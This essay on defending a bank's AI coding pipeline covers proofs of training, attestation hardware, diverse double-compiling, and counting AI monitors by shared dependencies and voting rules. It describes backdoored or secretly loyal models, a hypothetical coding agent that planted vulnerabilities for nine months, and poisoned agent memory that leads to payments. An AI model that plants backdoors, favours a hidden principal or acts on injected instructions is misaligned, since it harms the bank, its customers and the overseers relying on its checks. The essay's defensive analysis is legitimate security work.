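A vendor that does not want an auditor to see any of its data could use a zero-knowledge proof of training. The vendor first publishes hashes or similar commitments that fix the data and the model's weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that a stated training method, applied to those data, gives those weights. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training.

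Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested their system, Kaizen, on an image model with 10 million parameters. Each training step used only 16 images but took 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, regardless of how long the training had been.

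An earlier system, zkDL, was much faster. Its developers reported less than a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size. These proofs will probably come to need less computation, but a model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times larger than either network.

Secure hardware could provide similar assurance with much less computation. The chip hashes the program it is running and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. In principle, it could sign a statement that a certain program, given data with a certain hash, produced weights with a certain hash. The bank would have to trust the chip, but nobody would have to prove that every multiplication was done correctly.

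Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a related system from the company OPAQUE that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the customer's server proves that it is running approved software. The server's chips sign a one-time challenge along with a measurement of that software, and a separate program checks the signatures before it releases the key. OPAQUE says it has done this on an NVIDIA H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel chips. The public test suite is less convincing because it uses made-up evidence and skips the graphics chip.

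OPAQUE's check is meant to protect vendors from their customers, but the same sort of check could protect the bank from its vendors. The bank's software could refuse B's scores unless B's server proved that it was running the version an auditor had approved. That would partly fill the gap that signing leaves for models the bank can't download.

The chip's signature proves nothing if somebody has extracted the key, because they can then forge signatures that look the same as real ones. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. Such attacks matter more for the bank than for most users, since the chips are in the vendor's data centre, where a dishonest employee may be able to reach them.

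A proof or a secure chip can establish how a vendor made a model, but not whether the data were safe to use. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes verifiable claims about training and release, acknowledges that detecting subtle backdoors may still require separate testing.

### A tampered compiler, and how to catch it

An accurate training record also helps little if everyone who checks it uses the same tampered software. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

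A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. Compilers are programs too, and the previous version of a compiler often translates the new one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden behaviors. It added a secret password when it translated the program that checks passwords, and it added both behaviors to the new compiler when it translated the compiler's clean source code.

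The attacker could then delete all trace of the tampering from the source code, so anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. Recompiling the source wouldn't help either, because that would use the tampered compiler. A vendor that uses one model to write training data for the next has a loosely similar problem, since a planted trait might survive even though nobody wrote it into the new model's instructions.

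David A. Wheeler presented a remedy called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation. It uses the suspect compiler, that compiler's source code and an unrelated compiler.

1. Use the unrelated compiler to translate the suspect's source code. Call the result X.
2. Use X to translate the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler, byte by byte.

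X will not match the suspect, because different compilers produce different machine code from the same source. But if nobody has tampered with the suspect, it and X should produce the same output when they translate the same program, since both follow the same source code. Y should therefore match the suspect exactly. If it doesn't, the suspect contains something that isn't in its source.

The unrelated compiler can be slow, and it can even have been tampered with, as long as the tampering wouldn't affect this translation in the same way. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, which the comparison exposed.

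The same reasoning led the bank to buy from different vendors, but here the comparison is exact. To avoid detection, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The comparison shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so it will pass even if the source code contains a backdoor that everybody can read.

### Why retraining is a weaker comparison

The bank could similarly ask a different company to retrain C from the same data with unrelated software, then compare the two models. If malicious training software had planted a backdoor in the original, as in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model should not have it.

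But the two models would not have the same weights, even if both were clean. Every correct compiler has to follow the programming language's rules about what a program means. Training has no single correct result, so different software may round differently or shuffle the data in another order, and either can lead to a different but equally good model. Training also has no equivalent of Wheeler's second translation, which removes the harmless differences and leaves only the suspicious ones.

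The bank would therefore have to compare what the two models do. They would disagree on some edits for reasons unrelated to tampering, and a backdoor would add a disagreement only when the trigger was present.

The exact methods of Srivastava and colleagues could help if two independently written programs followed the same rounding rules. Any remaining difference in the weights would then need an explanation. Nobody seems to have shown this for a large language model, and programs that agree on so many details might end up sharing code.

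Retraining may be more valuable as a way to get a clean model for comparison. Several backdoor detectors that researchers have tried on small models need one, and retraining may be the bank's only way to be sure it has one. A version of C that another company trained with its own software would work, as long as the training data were clean.

### Which measure stops which attack

The table assumes that each measure works as intended and that the bank checks the result. "Build software" means the programs that train and package a model.

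| Measure | Swapped weights | Poisoned public data | Poisoned private data | Corrupted build software | Insider with the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the finished model | Detects it | No help | No help | No help | No help, unless someone spots an odd entry in the log |
| Inventory | Detects it only if the hashes are genuine | Shows which models used the source | Shows a shared supplier, if disclosed | Shows shared software, if listed | No help |
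| Tamper-resistant data store | No help | Traces it once someone finds the poison | Detects later changes to the data | No help | No help |
| Repeating the run with the same software | Detects it | Reproduces the backdoor | Detects only unrecorded data | May reproduce the backdoor | Detects a substituted model |
| Proof of training | Detects it | No help | Detects only data outside the committed set | Detects departures from the stated method | Detects a substituted model |
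| Secure hardware | Detects it | No help | Detects only unrecorded data | Detects unapproved versions | Detects a substituted model, unless the insider also has the chip's key |
| Retraining with different software | May reveal it | Reproduces the backdoor | Reproduces it if the data are the same | May reveal it | May reveal a substituted model |

Almost none of these measures catch poisoned public data, because the vendor collects the data honestly and every later record is accurate. The bank's best defences are still to scan C for backdoors and to choose models whose developers didn't use the same sources. An inventory helps the bank choose such models.

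Verification tools can also become shared dependencies. The bank would probably use one program to verify the signatures on all its downloads, and a tampered copy of that program could report any signature as valid. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to install the verification tool from PyPI, the same repository that attackers used to distribute tampered versions of LiteLLM. NVIDIA also advises users to check the tool's hash.

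Models from different vendors can also depend on the same signing key. NVIDIA's catalogue, for example, includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA. If the vendors of B and C had both downloaded their base models there, a thief with NVIDIA's key and access to the catalogue could replace both base models. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys, but companies that use its public service all rely on the same certificate authority and log.

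The bank can rely less on all of them for C. After the audit, it can store the hashes of C's files offline and check C against them with a separate program from the one it uses for other downloads. An attacker would then need more than a stolen vendor key to replace C.

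## What using several vendors achieves, and at what price

The bank already buys from different companies and lets their models check one another, as several researchers recommend. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that its employees can use one company's model to check another's work. If an attacker has compromised one developer, the other developers' models should still be trustworthy. They make this suggestion only in a footnote, because their report concentrates on four other defences.

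Banerjee gives a fuller version in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. A government that suspected one company's model of a secret loyalty could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and have them check one another's answers. The two models without the loyalty should then flag any discrepancies. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also want governments to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems they evaluate. Otherwise, an insider who planted a backdoor in a model might be able to remove the test that would have found it.

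### Which attacks a second vendor stops

A second vendor helps against an attacker who can reach only one company, because that attacker can't stop B or C from reporting problems with A. The attacker could be an engineer who poisons A's fine-tuning data, a thief who swaps A's weights, an executive who wants A to favour him, or a government that can give orders to A's vendor but not to the others.

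Using several vendors doesn't protect against an attack on something they share, such as a web page they all collected, a base model or a contractor. It also doesn't help if someone controls the bank's own software for collecting the verdicts. A state with recruits at every vendor can also bypass this protection.

Even when the attacker can tamper only with A, an untampered B must still detect the harm. The attacker may choose a flaw too subtle for B to detect, and models from different companies miss many of the same things. With a second vendor, the attacker has to get the flaw past B instead of tampering with B, and how much harder that is depends on how well B detects such flaws.

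Banerjee's version, in which every model does the whole task, works best when there is one right answer. If three models calculate what a customer owes and one gets a different figure, the bank knows which to look at first. But three models asked to fix the same software fault will write three different programs, possibly all correct, and someone has to work out which differences matter. The bank could run test payments through all three and compare the results, but this might miss a planted fault that needs a trigger. The bank would also pay for the work three times, whereas B only has to read what A wrote.

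Using several vendors also makes recovery easier. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined case from 2028, in which a company discovers that its coding agent has been adding vulnerabilities for nine months. Its customers have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. A bank with a sound model from another vendor could switch to that model at once and have it review A's old edits, starting with those B had rated most suspicious. The review would still miss some of the poisoned edits.

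### Counting groups instead of brands

The number of vendors is a poor measure of how many separate attacks the bank can withstand. A more useful count takes four steps.

1. Start from the bank's list of items an attacker could compromise and the models each one reaches. The vendors' bills of materials can help to fill it in.
2. Put models that share an item in the same group.
3. Count the groups.
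4. Take each item in turn, suppose an attacker controls it, and check whether a sound checker remains.

If the vendors of B and C built on the same download, the bank's three brands fall into only two groups. The bank should worry most about sharing between B and C, because A can go wrong without an attacker, and the checkers B and C are then the only safeguard.

Applied strictly, this procedure would put almost every model in one group, since most developers collect text from the public web and many use chips from the same makers. So the bank has to judge which shared items an attacker could realistically use to silence a checker. A shared base model clearly counts, a shared chip maker probably doesn't, and shared web text is in between.

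The fourth step has a precedent in reactor safety. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the NRC, Preckshot divides a protection system into blocks, the smallest parts whose internal failures cannot credibly spread to other equipment. The analyst assumes that all identical blocks fail together in the most harmful credible way, and works out whether the plant would still be safe. The analyst repeats this for each set of identical blocks before anyone decides which weaknesses to fix.

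This method suits the bank because it doesn't require anyone to explain how a failure would happen. The bank can't list every possible backdoor, but it can ask what would happen if every model built on a certain download approved everything.

### Six ways for checkers to differ

Preckshot also describes six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each by how much they help. The last column of the table applies them to the bank.

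| Kind | In a reactor | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue equipment backs up digital equipment | A fixed rule backs up a language model |
| Equipment | Computers have different processor designs | Models run on different chips and servers |
| Function | Control rods and boron injection both stop the reaction | One check reads code, and another limits how much money can leave |
| People | Different companies or management teams do the work | Different developers, or teams with separate access, train the models |
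| Signal | One sensor measures pressure and another measures neutrons | One checker reads the edit, and another reads the resulting payments |
| Software | Programs use different algorithms and logic | Models have different base models, training data and training software |

Buying from another vendor mainly adds human diversity, meaning that different people build the system. Preckshot ranks using a different company as the strongest form of human diversity, but considers the importance of human diversity the hardest to assess. A different manufacturer doesn't guarantee different equipment, because two suppliers may buy the same circuit board and sell it under their own labels. Vendors that fine-tune the same downloaded model do something similar. By Preckshot's criteria, digital systems from different manufacturers still need either different software or differences in both function and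 signal.

US nuclear guidelines from 1996 were more lenient. According to the National Academies' summary, they assumed that systems performing the same function were diverse enough if they came from different vendors, which is known as "nameplate" diversity. That would be a poor standard for the bank, because models from different vendors would pass even if they shared an ancestor.

Some differences between checks add almost no protection. Reactor engineers used to rely on some relays that tripped when they gained power and others that tripped when they lost it. This was less effective than expected, and in software the same difference takes only one instruction. The bank would make a similar mistake if it asked one model whether an edit was safe, then asked it whether the edit was dangerous, and counted the answers as two checks. A trigger that silenced the model on the first question would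 probably silence it on the second.

One trigger in an edit can reach both B and C, so a checker that reads something other than the edit might help the bank more than another vendor would. This third checker could run the edited software on test accounts and read only the payments it makes. The attacker would then have to get a trigger into the payment data as well.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) still lists Preckshot's nuclear method as useful guidance, but the method covers common-cause failures from hidden design defects rather than attacks. An attacker would look for whichever kind of diversity the bank had neglected, so the rankings may not carry over. The NRC also warns against relying only on a later method that scores a system's diversity numerically, because that method lacks benchmarking. A diversity score for AI models would have even less evidence behind it,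 so a written argument that others can challenge is probably more useful.

### Which checkers can fail together

Grouping checkers becomes awkward when one checker shares different items with different checkers. Suppose the bank buys a third checker, D, which shares a public code collection with B and a base model with C, while B and C share nothing. Putting all three in one group would be too pessimistic, because no single item is common to them all. Any division into two groups would separate D from at least one checker it shares an item with.

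Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, solved a similar problem for databases that keep copies of the same data on several servers, some of which an attacker may control. They start from a list of fail-prone sets, groups of servers that might fail together, for example because one organisation runs them all or because they have identical hardware and software. The method assumes that one set on the list contains all the corrupt servers. A user accepts a value only if no single fail-prone set contains every server reporting it, so at least one of those servers must be sound.

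The bank can treat approvals in the same way. Its fail-prone sets are {B, D} and {C, D}. If S is the set of checkers that approve an edit, the rule is:

accept the edit only if S ⊄ F for every fail-prone set F

The symbol ⊄ means "is not contained in". Approval from B and D isn't enough, because one attack on the code collection could have corrupted both. Approval from C and D isn't enough either. Approval from B and C is enough even without D, so D's approval never changes the result. The bank has paid for a third checker whose approval adds no protection against tampering, although D might still detect an accidental error the others missed.

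The bank also wants to keep working if corrupt checkers reject everything. This requires that no two fail-prone sets together include all the checkers, but here two of them do. If an attacker used the shared base model to make C and D reject every edit, B's approval would not be enough, and every edit would go to the engineer. Three checkers are enough to avoid this if any one might be corrupt but no two can fail together. Malkhi and Reiter's system needs more than four servers to tolerate a single corrupt server, because its users must also handle slow replies and out-of-date copies.

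This approach works only if the list covers what the attacker can corrupt. An attacker who corrupts both the code collection and the base model falls outside the bank's assumptions and can control all three checkers. Also, unlike an uncorrupted server, which returns the data it holds, an uncorrupted checker may approve a harmful edit by mistake. The rule therefore guarantees only that at least one uncorrupted checker approved the edit.

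### How many objections should hold an edit

Suppose the bank has three checkers that share nothing. Each has a 1% chance of being corrupt and objects to 2% of harmless edits. The bank could hold an edit when any one checker objects, or only when a majority does.

If one objection is enough to block an edit, the attacker needs to corrupt all three checkers to be sure of getting an edit through. The chance of that is 0.01³, or 0.000001. A harmless edit gets through only if no checker objects, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

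Under majority rule, two corrupt checkers are enough for the attacker, and two mistaken objections are enough for a false alarm:

P(at least two corrupt) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

P(false alarm) = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

If the checkers turn out to share a dependency that has a 0.001 chance of compromise, that figure adds to both risks.

| Rule | Joint compromise, nothing shared | Joint compromise, one shared dependency | False alarms |
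|---|---|---|---|
| Any one objection holds the edit | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 5.9% |
| Two objections hold the edit | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.12% |

With 5,000 harmless edits a day, the stricter rule would hold about 294 and majority rule about 6. At three minutes each, an engineer would spend nearly 15 hours a day on them under the stricter rule and 18 minutes under majority rule.

When the checkers share nothing, the extra work makes joint compromise about 300 times less likely. With the shared dependency, it makes joint compromise only about 1.3 times less likely, and the engineer still has 50 times as many false alarms. Removing the shared dependency would reduce the risk of joint compromise far more than tightening the rule.

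Sound checkers also miss harmful edits, which is another reason to prefer the stricter rule. Suppose the attacker controls one of three checkers, and each of the other two independently misses 20% of harmful edits. If one objection is enough to block an edit, a harmful edit passes only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time. Under majority rule, both have to object to block it, so it passes whenever at least one misses it, which happens 36% of the time.

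The false-alarm figures also assume that the checkers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, several of them may well flag the same strange but harmless edit. If they all flagged the same harmless edits, both rules would have a false-alarm rate of 2%. The bank should measure how much the checkers' false alarms overlap on its own edits before choosing a rule, and it could use the stricter rule only for edits that affect where money goes.

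### When two sources count as one

An experiment with AI agents tested what happens when a defender counts sources without checking what they have in common. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. If a false instruction from a web page gets into those notes, the agent may act on it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) built a defence that records the origin of every note. Information from an untrusted source can't lead to a payment or similar action unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

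Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, different organisations control them, and they don't draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and a confirmation from its bank would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not, because they belong to one domain.

Louck then gave a simulated attacker control of some trusted sources and measured how often attacks succeeded on three AI models.

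| Sources the attacker controlled | Confirmations needed | Simple count | Count by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two in different domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in different domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The second row supports counting groups instead of brands. The third row shows the limit of counting, which cannot help once the attacker controls as many independent sources as the rule requires. The rate was probably below 100% because the agents did not always attempt the harmful action.

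These results follow almost directly from the rules, because two sources in one domain count as one and so can't supply two confirmations. The domain-aware count also depends on knowing which domain each source belongs to, which is what the bank finds hardest to establish about its models. Louck recognises that apparently separate sources may share hidden dependencies and suggests mapping them. The sources in this experiment also confirmed facts, such as where a payment should go, which is simpler than judging code.

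A higher threshold can send more legitimate actions to a person for confirmation. In a separate test, this happened to every legitimate action with fewer independent sources than the rule required. Similarly, if the bank required approval from three groups but had only two, every edit would go to the engineer. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine actions that are easy to reverse, and more for large payments, changes to permissions and bulk transfers of data. For the most serious actions, Louck recommends fresh approval from the user.

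### What the extra vendors cost

Each outside vendor that checks the bank's edits sees the bank's payment code, so an attacker needs to reach only one vendor to steal it, whereas corrupting all the checkers requires reaching every group. If each vendor has a 2% chance of a leak each year, independently of the others, using three raises the chance of at least one leak from 2% to 5.9%. The breach at Mercor showed how much a single supplier can expose. The bank can reduce this risk by running C on its own servers and removing customer details from what it sends elsewhere, although a checker with less context may miss more.

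Each vendor also brings software, access keys and staff that an attacker can target. A checker only needs to read edits and return verdicts, so the bank should give it no other access. Even then, a corrupt checker can do damage by raising false objections. According to the NRC guidance, a common-cause failure can set off a safety system when nothing is wrong, as well as stop it working when needed. If any one objection can hold up an edit, one corrupt checker can delay every urgent repair or hide a real alarm among hundreds of false ones.

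An outside monitor may also be worse at the job. Preckshot warns that a company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but also many basic errors. Unlike an outsider, A's own vendor can inspect A's internal activity and may see reasoning that it hides from customers. Its monitor might therefore catch more accidental misbehaviour, while an outside monitor protects better against the vendor's own staff. The bank could use both, as long as it counts the vendor's monitor in A's group.

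There are also few strong checkers. Banerjee and Aarne name three developers, and once the bank has bought A from one of them, only two are left to supply checkers. If one company pulls far ahead, as Banerjee expects, all the outside checkers will be much weaker than the model they check. He sees no easy remedy, because using antitrust law against a company winning on merit would go against its spirit. He concludes that checking across companies is "probably not a silver bullet" but still worth doing.

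The case for a second checker is much stronger than the case for a third. Suppose, as before, that each checker has a 1% chance of being compromised on its own, and that all of them share a dependency that has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. If one checker's objection is enough to hold an edit, the chance that every checker is corrupt is about 1.1% with one checker, 0.11% with two and 0.10% with three. The second checker cuts the risk by about 90%, and the third cuts the remaining risk by only about 10%, but the third vendor sees as much of the bank's code as the second.

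### Rules and people

The bank can get a more independent check from something that isn't a language model. A short program that refuses payments to any account not on an approved list has no training data to poison and shares no ancestor with A. Preckshot ranks using a different technology first among differences in design. Simplicity also helps because, according to the NRC guidance, only fairly simple digital systems can be tested completely, with few exceptions.

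Louck compared a fixed rule with a model that screened notes for malicious content. Across eight models, attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time without a defence and 10.6% of the time with the screening model. One of the models flagged nothing as the screener. With the fixed rule, no attack succeeded in 4,032 runs. The rule took about a microsecond per decision, while a screening model took about two seconds. Agents completed as many legitimate tasks with the rule as they did without a defence.

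The rule did so well partly because it required only a simple check of whether information from an untrusted source had enough independent support. That check couldn't have shown whether a change to a rounding rule was fraudulent. It also didn't stop false notes from influencing an agent's answers, as opposed to its payments.

The bank could write rules that cap the total it pays out each day and compare every payment with what the customer authorised. The rules would limit the damage from a fraudulent edit even if every AI checker had approved it, and would also catch some accidental bugs. But A maintains the payment software, so the bank has to keep the rules in a separate system that A can't change.

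The engineer is also very different from the models, but her time is scarce. The NRC's policy on computer-based reactor protection accepts manual action as a backup when operators have enough time and information. It also requires displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers. By the same reasoning, the engineer shouldn't rely on A's summary of an edit or ask B to explain it, because she would be depending on the models she is supposed to check. She needs to see the edit itself and test results from a system that A can't alter.

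Her approval should also apply only to the edit she read. In Louck's design, each approval works once and becomes invalid if the recipient or amount changes, so nobody can substitute a different payment afterwards.

The bank also has to limit her workload. If she had to review 294 held edits a day, she would probably start approving them without reading them, and the stricter voting rule would have deprived the bank of its best independent check. If the bank can add only one safeguard to B and C, a payment limit outside A's control will probably protect it better than a third checker, and it won't require the bank to show its code to anyone else.
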